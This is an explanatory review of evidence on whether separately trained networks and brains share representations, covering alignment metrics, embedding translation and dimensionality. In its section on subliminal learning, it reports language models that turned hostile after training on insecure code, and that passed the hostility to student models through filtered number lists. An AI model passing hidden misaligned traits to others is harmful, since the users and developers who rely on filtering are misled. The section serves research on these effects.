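The second comparison used models that share no type of input. Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest overlap. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the neighbours of each caption matched those of its image, in a roughly linear relationship. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, scored higher than vision models trained on pictures alone. The CLIP models' scores fell after further training on image classification.

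The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on a single pair of layers. The overlap is far above chance, but more than four fifths of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference that needs explaining.

Part of the gap comes from the captions, which leave out much of what the images show. Huh and colleagues had a language model condense very detailed image descriptions to several lengths, and the longer versions gave higher alignment. This part of the gap therefore does not count against the hypothesis.

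The result also depends on the measure. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not matter. When they restricted CKA to nearby inputs, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank.

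### What survives a correction for size

Larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues at EPFL, traces this to the width and number of the models' layers.

Take two tables of pure noise, with $n$ inputs and $d_x$ and $d_y$ units. The covariance between a unit of one and a unit of the other should be zero, but in a finite sample it never is exactly. CKA squares these small errors and adds them up, and if every unit has variance 1 their expected sum is

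$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $C$ is the table of covariances. After CKA's usual normalisation, the score for pure noise comes to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{n+d_x}\cdot\frac{d_y}{n+d_y}}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 1,024 such units would score about 0.5. If one layer had 8,192 units, the score would be about 0.67. Units in real networks are correlated, which should reduce the effect, but the widest models in the Platonic comparison have eight units for every input. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width.

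Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so deeper models have more opportunities to match by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times, using the same shuffle for all layers of a model. The scores show what the method produces when there is no relationship. The researchers then set a threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$:

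$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the maximum is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and any score below 0.5 becomes zero. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest score would not be enough, because picking the highest score inflates the result.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kinds of models and the same number of Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The trend also disappeared for SVCCA, which allows linear maps between the two systems, so the strictness of CKA cannot fully explain the result. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

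Even a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no alignment after the correction. The models therefore tend to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. The same contrast appeared between language and video models. Their neighbour overlap rose with the size of the language model only if the video model was also large.

The reanalysis removes much of the evidence that networks approach one common geometry as they improve. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, though, and models could share some global structure at every size even without a trend. The remaining agreement on neighbours is too weak to establish a shared basis. Gröger and colleagues present their version as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a shared global geometry would imply shared neighbours but not the reverse.

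*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) tests for convergence beyond everyday images and text by comparing 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. Some are built so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it, while others must learn this from data. Using five collections of structures, the study reports statistically significant alignment across input types, training tasks and architectures. Huh and colleagues had thought that special-purpose systems like these might not converge. However, statistical significance indicates only that the alignment is unlikely to be due to chance, and even a small overlap can be significant.

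### Translation without paired examples

All these scores require the researcher to know which caption belongs to which image. If two state spaces have the same shape, the researcher should be able to work out the pairing from the shapes alone. For example, a vision model and a language model might both place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "airplane". With enough such relations, only one way of matching the captions to the images may fit.

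Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. They averaged a vision model's states over all images of a class, and a language model's over several phrases naming it. This gave one point per class in each space. They computed the similarities $X_{ij}$ between classes in the vision model and $Y_{ij}$ in the language model, and looked for the matching $\pi$ that made the two tables agree best:

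$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\ell\left(X_{ij},\,Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right),$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement between two entries. Ten classes have 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all.

Most pairs of models beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The best vision models, from the DINOv2 family, learn from images without labels or captions. They reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. Six of these classes are animals and four are vehicles, so a method that only told animals from vehicles would get about 20% right. The higher scores must therefore reflect finer relations between the classes. Training method affected accuracy more than model size did, which fits poorly with the idea that scale drives convergence.

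Schnaus and colleagues matched larger sets of classes only when they selected the classes first. They used the correct pairing to find the classes on which the two models agreed best, then hid the pairing and tried to recover it. Accuracy was high for small sets, sometimes for up to about 40 classes, and declined for larger ones. An arbitrary set of classes would do worse. They also note that an abstract concept such as freedom of speech may have no visual counterpart, and that several matchings can fit equally well.

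In a more demanding test, they had an algorithm sort the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters and then matched the clusters to the class names, without using labelled pictures at any step. The best combination labelled 51% of pictures correctly, which is poor for an image classifier but well above the 10% expected from guessing.

Schnaus and colleagues matched two sets that contained the same classes. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted something harder, which was to translate between text-embedding models using texts that did not overlap at all. They took a million short passages for one model and a different million for the other, from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. Their system, vec2vec, has an input adapter for each model ($A_1$, $A_2$), a shared network $T$, and an output adapter for each model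 ($B_1$, $B_2$). To translate from the first model to the second, it computes

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1 .$$

With no correct translations to learn from, the training relies on indirect checks. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and training adjusts the translator until the discriminator fails. A second discriminator does the same in the shared space. These checks alone would allow the translator to turn the embedding of a passage about football into a realistic embedding of one about cooking, so Jha and colleagues also penalise the system if translating an embedding there and back fails to return the original. They add penalties if passing an embedding through the shared space and back to its original model's space changes it, or if translation changes the similarities between passages.

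They tested the result on new passages in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the nearest embedding in the second model belonged to the same passage. The table gives the share of correct translations for some pairs, with each model's underlying network in brackets.

| From and to | No translation | vec2vec, same kind of text | vec2vec, tweets | vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
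| GTE (BERT) to Stella (BERT) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stella (BERT) to GTR (T5) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Granite (RoBERTa) to GTR (T5) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite (RoBERTa) to GTE (BERT) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR (T5) to E5 (BERT) | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Across all 20 directions between five models, translation accuracy on the familiar kind of text was between 0.82 and 1.00. However, six of the directions connect models built on BERT, an older language model, and these matched at 0.99 or better without translation. The real evidence comes from the other 14 directions, where the results are impressive because standard matching methods got almost no matches right, even though they could see the set of possible answers.

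The results on medical records show how much the translation depends on the text it learned from. From GTR to E5, only 1% of the records were matched correctly, although the translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct ones. That similarity is weak evidence of a good translation, because E5 gives almost all texts embeddings that point in similar directions. On the ordinary passages, a standard method averaged 0.83 while matching almost none of them correctly.

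Jha and colleagues describe their results as support for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that models trained with the same objective on the same type of data share a latent space that can be learned without paired examples. The results are strong evidence that text-embedding models share a good deal of structure, but weaker evidence that they share a basis. The adapters are non-linear, and each vec2vec system learns its own common space for two models, so the experiment does not establish that one set of coordinates works for all the models. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

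### Traits that pass between related models

Experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait of another from data unrelated to the trait, suggest that networks have many peculiarities that they do not share. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up of numbers and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

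Undesirable traits passed on the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, and this training also made it give hostile answers to ordinary questions. A student model trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 then generated gave hostile answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

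The trait generally failed to pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues tested every pairing of GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o, and separately paired GPT-4.1 nano with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. They used only animal preferences that each model could pass to a copy of itself. The one clear exception was the pairing of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

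A short argument explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student have the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step $\Delta$ that makes it favour owls. Take any unrelated input, and let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The step changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$. If the student now learns to copy this output by reducing the squared error, its weights move in the direction $J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is

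$$\Delta\cdot J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

The student therefore moves at least partly towards the teacher, unless the overlap is exactly zero, which is rare. A student with other starting weights has a different $J$, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the owls, so the guarantee does not hold. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version and demonstrated the effect in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's responses to random noise.

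Later work has found that a common starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They measured how often, and by how much, a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

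| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median increase among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
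| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, even between Pythia and OLMo, but it was much weaker than between identical models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, another Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama model in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run.

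Weak transfer between unrelated models does not necessarily mean that they share a hidden geometry. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as in the originals. These still produced between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, so much of the signal there came from how often each number appeared. In OLMo they produced between 5% and 36%. The researchers also trained students directly on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Traits then passed between most pairs of different models, and identical pairs had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities included those of animal names, and when the researchers excluded them, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model of 160 million parameters to one of 410 million.

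Researchers also dispute whether the effect depends on the training technique. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which adapts a model by training small additions to its weights. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect does not require LoRA.

Subliminal learning is a problem for the strongest form of universality, in which networks share individual directions and all the accidental links between them. If GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen linked owls to the same numbers, one model's number lists should have affected the other. The experiments do not refute a shared subspace, because two models can represent owls in corresponding ways and still link them to different numbers.

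### How much shared training data explains

Networks might resemble one another simply because they learned from the same material. None of the studies above varies only the overlap in training data and measures how similar the resulting states are. The OLMo comparison by Tang and colleagues comes closest. It found that shared training text increased the transfer of a trait slightly more than shared starting weights did, but such transfer may have little to do with the geometry of the states.

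Networks don't need identical training data to converge. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, DINOv2 learned from images and the language models learned from text, yet their neighbours overlap. Huh and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a simple learned map to join the early layers of a network trained on pictures of objects to the later layers of one trained on pictures of places. The combined network still performed well.

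Datasets that share no files can still have the same statistics. For example, Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 pictures, then used the counts to arrange 20 colours in space, placing colours that often occurred together close to each other. They made similar arrangements from two language models' embeddings of colour words. Both methods gave roughly the same layout as a standard map of human colour perception. The layouts were compared only by eye and for only 20 colours, but the match suggests that pictures and text can lead to the same structure because both reflect how colours occur in the world.

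In other cases, a common origin is the more likely explanation. The three embedding models built on BERT matched without translation, presumably because they inherited the same weights. CLIP's vision model learned from captions, so its higher alignment with language models is weak evidence for spontaneous convergence. Among the 78 vision models, those that solved the most tasks had probably learned from large collections of natural photographs, while many of the weaker ones had learned from artificial images. If so, the more capable models also had more similar training data, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

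The inputs used in the test can also create similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a network's states depend on its inputs as well as its training, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment. Schnaus and colleagues found that the alignment score fell steadily as they shuffled the pairing of images and text, both for trained networks and for networks with random weights. The fall alone is therefore not evidence that training made the models alike. Two similar photographs tend to produce similar states in almost any network, and their captions tend to use similar words.

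The correction by Gröger and colleagues does not remove this effect. Shuffling the captions shows what the score would be if images and text were unrelated, but an untrained network's states still depend on its inputs. To measure how much of the similarity comes from learning, researchers would also have to subtract the score of untrained networks with the same architecture.

Huh and colleagues mention another common cause besides the data. Researchers often try to make AI systems reason and perform like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. These shared preferences may explain some of the convergence.

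## How many dimensions are shared

Most comparisons of separately trained networks summarize their agreement in a single score. A moderate score could come from close agreement on three dimensions or looser agreement on three thousand, so it does not show whether the shared basis is low-dimensional. Determining that requires counting the shared dimensions, and the count depends heavily on the method.

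### Three measures of dimension

Principal component analysis starts with a system's recorded states for many inputs. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called components, and $\lambda_n$ is the variance along the $n$th component.

The linear dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all the states. Noise spreads real recordings over every available dimension, so researchers usually count the components needed to reach a fixed share $\alpha$ of the total variance, often between 80% and 99%:

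$$D_\alpha=\min\Big\{K:\ \sum_{n=1}^{K}\lambda_n\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{n}\lambda_n\Big\}.$$

The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the square of the summed variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_n\lambda_n\right)^2}{\sum_n\lambda_n^2}.$$

The ratio is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one component dominates.

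The intrinsic dimension $D$ is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state on the surface where the states lie, which may be curved. The tip of a clock hand moves on a circle, which has a linear dimension of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone fixes the position. A classic method for estimating $D$ counts the pairs of states within a distance $r$ of each other. For small $r$ the count grows as $r^D$, so doubling $r$ doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. The number of states required grows exponentially with $D$, and with too few states the estimate comes out too low.

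Linear and intrinsic dimension can differ widely even in simple systems. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 recurrent units to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. A linear method found seven dimensions in one network's states. Their own method, which estimates the dimension in small neighbourhoods and discards the visibly curved ones, gave about 2.4. The expected value is two, because the response direction and the time since the trial began are enough to identify a state.

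The right measure of dimension for the cognitive universality hypothesis depends on which alignment maps the hypothesis allows. A non-linear map can flatten a curved surface, but a linear map has to keep every dimension the surface bends through. Those extra dimensions can be useful. For example, adding four hours on a clock rotates the hand, and a rotation is linear in the two coordinates of the clock face. If the angle is the only coordinate, adding four hours isn't linear, because the angle has to jump back to zero after a full turn.

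Even the two linear measures can disagree by a factor of more than ten. Suppose a layer has 1,000 components and the variance of the $n$th is $1/n$. The variances add up to 7.49 and their squares to 1.64, so the participation ratio is $7.49^2/1.64$, or about 34. But reaching 90% of the variance takes 473 components. The count is 224 for a threshold of 80% and 928 for 99%.

| Variance of the $n$th component | Number of components | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of the variance |
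|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| $1/n$ | 1,000 | 34 | 473 |
| $1/n$ | 10,000 | 58 | about 3,760 |
| $1/n^{1.5}$ | 1,000 | 5 | about 40 |

The last three rows are power laws, in which the variance of the $n$th component is proportional to $n^{-a}$ for some exponent $a$. Researchers call such a spectrum scale-free because it looks the same at every range of ranks, with no drop to mark a natural place to stop counting. With an exponent of 1, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance also depends on the size of the recording. It rises eightfold when the total number of components rises tenfold.

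### A few dimensions that recur

The best evidence for a small set of shared dimensions comes from vision networks. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) analysed more than 200,000 principal components from three groups of trained networks. The first group had 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the second had 19 networks with different architectures, and the third had nine networks with the same architecture but different training tasks, such as recognising objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. They used linear regression to predict each component's values on held-out images from the activity of each of the other networks in its group. They defined the component's universality as the median correlation between predicted and actual values.

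Most components scored near 0, but a small group scored close to 1. Every layer examined, including the deepest, contained universal components. These tended to have high variance, although some of the ten largest components in a layer scored poorly.

To find out what the universal components encode, Chen and Bonner examined the 100 highest-scoring components from the last layer before the output in networks trained on different tasks. These components grouped photographs by subject, such as people, sports, animals and food. Distances between images along these components correlated at 0.37 with distances between embeddings of the images' captions. For the 100 lowest-scoring components, the correlation was zero.

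Chen and Bonner also tested untrained networks. They found universal components there too, but these mostly tracked coarse gradients of brightness and had almost no relation to the captions. The semantic content that trained networks share must therefore come from learning.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal components, its similarity to human visual cortex hardly fell and in some cases rose. Networks and brains could still share more than five or ten dimensions, because the similarity score came from representational similarity analysis, which weights each dimension by its variance. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) found in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* that a conventional version of this analysis is sensitive to only a handful of leading dimensions. Removing the others would therefore make little difference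 to the score even if networks and brains shared them.

The low universality scores may also understate how much the networks share. Chen and Bonner had 872 images for fitting and testing each regression, which is few for finding a weak component among thousands of units. On the other hand, most of the networks had learned from the same pictures, which may have made them more alike. In a preliminary comparison, networks trained on different collections, including one of faces and one of places, still shared a subset of dimensions. Chen and Bonner stress that universality is relative to the networks compared. For example, if researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, the count would be universal within that set.

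Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for recurring dimensions in a more varied collection of 162 models. They ran 22,248 photographs, from 1,854 categories of object, through each model and recorded the last layer before the output. From these states they built a table $S$ of similarities between all pairs of photographs. They then approximated it with a table $W$ that has 50 columns and no negative entries:

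$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert S-WW^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each photograph. No entry is negative, so dimensions can only add to the similarity of two photographs, which makes them easier to interpret. The restriction also limits the choice of axes, since rotating the columns would usually make some entries negative. A recurring column is thus closer to a privileged axis than to a shared subspace, though it need not correspond to any single unit.

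To measure how often a dimension recurs, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's score is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners, corrected for the similarity that remains after shuffling the photographs. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Separate runs of the method on the same model typically reached an agreement of only 0.84. Taking that as the practical maximum, the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. There is therefore no sharp line between universal dimensions and the rest.

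As in Chen and Bonner's study, the recurring dimensions were mostly semantic. Online raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they recognised a shared concept, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a similar appearance. The model-specific dimensions that raters could interpret tended to capture visual features such as colour and texture.

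Mahner and colleagues then tried to explain why some models have more universal dimensions than others, but most of the obvious factors did not explain the difference. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark (−0.04), or with its number of parameters (0.08). Among 64 models trained on the same labelled images, scores did not differ significantly between convolutional networks, transformers and other architectures. Models trained on a much larger version of ImageNet scored no higher than comparable models trained on the usual one. Seven CLIP models with different training data had more similar scores than seven models picked at random.

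The training task did matter among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in their scores, and networks trained on object and scene recognition scored highest. Several of the negative results also come from very few models. For example, among ten networks that learned without labels, those trained with contrastive methods scored considerably higher than the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of these methods train a network to recognise two altered versions of one image as the same. In a separate comparison of four networks, one trained only on faces scored about half as high as those trained on varied objects, so the content of the training images may matter even if their number does not.

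Mahner and colleagues chose to use 50 dimensions and report that their main results do not depend on that number, so the study does not establish that models share 50 dimensions. It also provides evidence against a small universal basis. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time, the loss in accuracy of the similarity table had almost no relation to how universal the dimension was. The dimensions specific to a model were as important to its similarity structure as the shared ones, so a description using only the shared dimensions would leave out much of how the model arranges its inputs.

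### Shared directions in the weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report, based on more than 1,200 models, that the weights of networks with the same architecture share a few directions in each layer, whatever their training data. This does not directly test the cognitive universality hypothesis, which concerns internal states that change with every input, because weights are fixed once training ends.

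For each layer, Kaushik and colleagues stacked the weights of all the models, subtracted the average and applied a method related to principal component analysis. In 500 LoRA adaptations of the language model Mistral-7B, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions. They also rebuilt the weights of image classifiers, except those in the first and last layers, from 16 shared directions. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for classifiers from the collection used to find the directions, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five new ones.

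A low-dimensional family of weights does not imply low-dimensional states. For example, suppose each one-layer network in a set multiplies its input by a different nonzero constant $c$. The weight matrices $cI$ all lie on a single line, yet each network's states have as many dimensions as its inputs. Low-dimensional states don't imply a low-dimensional family of weights either. If every input is a multiple $tv$ of one vector $v$, each network's states $W(tv)=t\,Wv$ lie on a line, however much the weights $W$ vary between networks.

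Weights and states are connected because a layer's output, before any constant offset or non-linear function, is a weighted sum of the columns of its weight matrix. If the columns of every model lay in one subspace, these outputs would too. But the models could still use that subspace differently, with one representing cats where another represents dogs. Researchers can rule this out only by running the same inputs through both models.

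Kaushik and colleagues distinguish their claim about weights from universality in representations, which they consider easier to demonstrate because representations depend directly on the data. They add that no current method can compare the weight subspaces of different architectures, so the finding cannot yet extend to brains. All 500 Mistral adaptations also modify the same base model, which must explain part of the result. The evidence from independently trained networks is more limited. Nine image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets averaged 81.0% accuracy, which fell to 77.9% when the researchers projected their weights onto a shared subspace.

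### Power laws in visual cortex

Recordings from visual cortex are the main evidence against a small number of dimensions. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in awake mice viewing up to 2,800 natural images. The variance of the $n$th component fell as $1/n$, the spectrum in the second and third rows of the table above. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the mice's responses still followed a power law after the researchers removed this structure from the images.

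Two later analyses of mouse visual cortex reach different but compatible conclusions about how high-dimensional the responses are. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, a 2025 reanalysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses new methods for separating signal from noise. It finds that the variance falls faster among the later components than among the early ones, which makes the responses substantially lower-dimensional than a $1/n$ law implies. Fadanni and colleagues applied their local method to the original data from one mouse and still found a high-dimensional surface. Both results can hold because the reanalysis measures how much variance the later components hold, while the local method estimates how many coordinates the surface has. In macaques, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque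 V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent close to 1, but from only 166 neurons.

A common explanation for an exponent near 1 is that a slower decline would make the code too sensitive, so tiny changes in an image would cause large changes in activity. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, argue that large populations of neurons tolerate such sensitivity well, and derive the law from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. Either explanation could account for different brains having spectra of the same shape, without implying that the brains share the same dimensions. Two people could have identical spectra but encode images along different dimensions.

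Gauthaman and colleagues tested this directly with brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. Using some of the images, they found the rotation that best aligned one person's responses with another's. On the remaining images, they measured how strongly the two people's responses varied together along each dimension, relative to the reliable variance within each person:

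$$r_k(X,Y)=\frac{\Sigma_k(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\Sigma_k(X,X)\,\Sigma_k(Y,Y)}} .$$

Here $\Sigma_k(X,Y)$ is the covariance between the two people along the $k$th dimension, and the terms in the denominator are the corresponding values for repeated viewings by the same person. Within one person, the spectrum followed a power law over almost 10,000 dimensions. Between people, the researchers detected shared structure in more than 100 dimensions. This number is lower partly because only 766 images were available for comparing people. When the researchers matched the brains by anatomy alone, without fitting a rotation, they found only about ten shared dimensions.

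Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over groups of neighbouring ranks because noise hides most of the weaker dimensions, so their results don't identify a hundred dimensions individually. This may help explain why Chen and Bonner found so few universal components in networks, since they scored each component separately and could easily miss a signal spread thinly over many. Another possible reason is that human brains have more in common with one another than vision networks do. The correlations between people were still imperfect, and individual differences grew gradually at higher ranks.

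The variance that people shared fell roughly as $1/n^{1.5}$. If it did so exactly over 1,000 dimensions, the participation ratio would be about 5, and about 40 dimensions would hold 90% of the variance, as in the last row of the table. A researcher could therefore call the shared code five-dimensional or say that it has no clear upper limit. The five-dimensional description is adequate for predicting most of the response, but it leaves out weaker dimensions that carry reliable information about the image. These figures are only illustrative because the exponent depends on the statistical method.

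Gauthaman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is linear, and that the shared responses could lie on a curved surface with fewer intrinsic dimensions. A non-linear version of the hypothesis could therefore still be true. The linear version is harder to defend, because it requires the number of shared coordinates to level off as inputs become more varied, and the number shows no sign of doing so within the available set of images.

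Work on artificial networks also suggests that many dimensions are shared. Vision networks with higher-dimensional states tend to be better at predicting how monkey and human visual cortex will respond to new images. This evidence is weaker, however, because a regression with more dimensions to combine can predict better even if many of them have no counterpart in the brain.

### Why the best number of dimensions changes with experience

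The number of dimensions a system needs to generalise well may depend on how many examples it has seen. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) derives this from a mathematical model of learning. In the model, a few hidden variables, such as an object's size and position, produce both the stimuli and the neural activity. Each task divides the space of hidden variables in two with a flat boundary. A simple readout learns this division from $p$ labelled examples of neural activity. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, it subtracts the average activity for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones and uses the resulting direction to classify new activity.

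Under certain conditions, the average error over all such tasks depends on four quantities and falls when any one of them rises while the others stay fixed. The first is how strongly the activity responds to the hidden variables. The second is how well the code separates those variables, ideally with equal variance and along directions at right angles to each other. The third is how separate the noise is from these directions, and the fourth is the participation ratio.

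More dimensions help when a readout is trained on only a few examples. The readout also picks up accidental features of those examples, which cause errors only to the extent that they line up with the activity on new trials. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 in ten dimensions but 0.03 in 1,000, so accidental features do much less harm in a high-dimensional code. With many examples, the accidental features average out, and the number of dimensions no longer directly affects the error. The remaining error depends on how well the code separates the variables from one another and from noise.

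The four quantities are not independent. Raising the number of dimensions can weaken the code's overall response to the hidden variables, so a system with few examples should not necessarily use as many dimensions as possible. Wakhloo and colleagues show that when examples are scarce, the best code gives most of its variance to the variables that are informative about the most tasks. It compresses the rest, because the readout has too little data to learn how to use them. As examples accumulate, the best code expands the less informative variables and its participation ratio rises. It keeps independent variables at right angles regardless of the number of examples.

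The formula predicted readout errors in artificial networks and in recordings from macaque visual cortex. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) reports that the version of the study later published in *Nature Neuroscience* also found the predicted shift from compressed to expanded codes in rats as they learned.

If the theory is right, capable systems may not all share the same number of dimensions. An animal that has just begun to learn about its surroundings and a network trained on millions of images would do best with different numbers, even if the same hidden variables determined what both saw. They would be most likely to share the variables useful for many tasks, which fits the finding that broad concepts such as animals and food recur across vision models. But the theory describes the best code for a single system with a simple linear readout, and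 it does not guarantee that two real systems will both develop that code.

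## Whether operations carry over between systems

Measures such as CKA and neighbour overlap compare where two systems place the same inputs, but they don't measure how either system then uses those states. Suppose two networks have identical states in some layer, with one coordinate for an animal's size and another for its danger. The first network's later layers use only size, and the second's use only danger. Every similarity measure gives this layer a perfect score, but if a researcher raises the size coordinate, only the first network's output changes.

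### From Newell's law to interchange interventions

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, stated an early form of the commuting condition in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He called it the representation law:

$$\text{decode}\big[\text{encode}(T)\big(\text{encode}(X)\big)\big]=T(X).$$

Here $X$ is a situation in the world and $T$ is something that changes it. A chess player considering a move encodes the board, carries out the mental counterpart of the move and decodes the resulting position, which should match the board after the real move. Unlike the cognitive universality hypothesis, which connects two systems to a common space, the law connects one mind to the world. If two systems obey the law for the same situations and changes, a researcher can translate between them by decoding from one and encoding into the other. But the equation puts no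 limit on how complicated the encoding and decoding can be.

In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel added a requirement about use. He argued that a brain represents some aspect of the world when processes in the brain correspond to relations in the world and the animal's behaviour depends on that correspondence. One of his examples is the desert ant, which wanders far from its nest to find food and then runs almost straight home. Gallistel explains this by proposing that the ant keeps a running total of its movements, so that adding to the total corresponds to moving across the ground. If an experimenter carries an ant that is about to return to a different spot, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have led home from the original spot, because being carried does not change the total that guides it.

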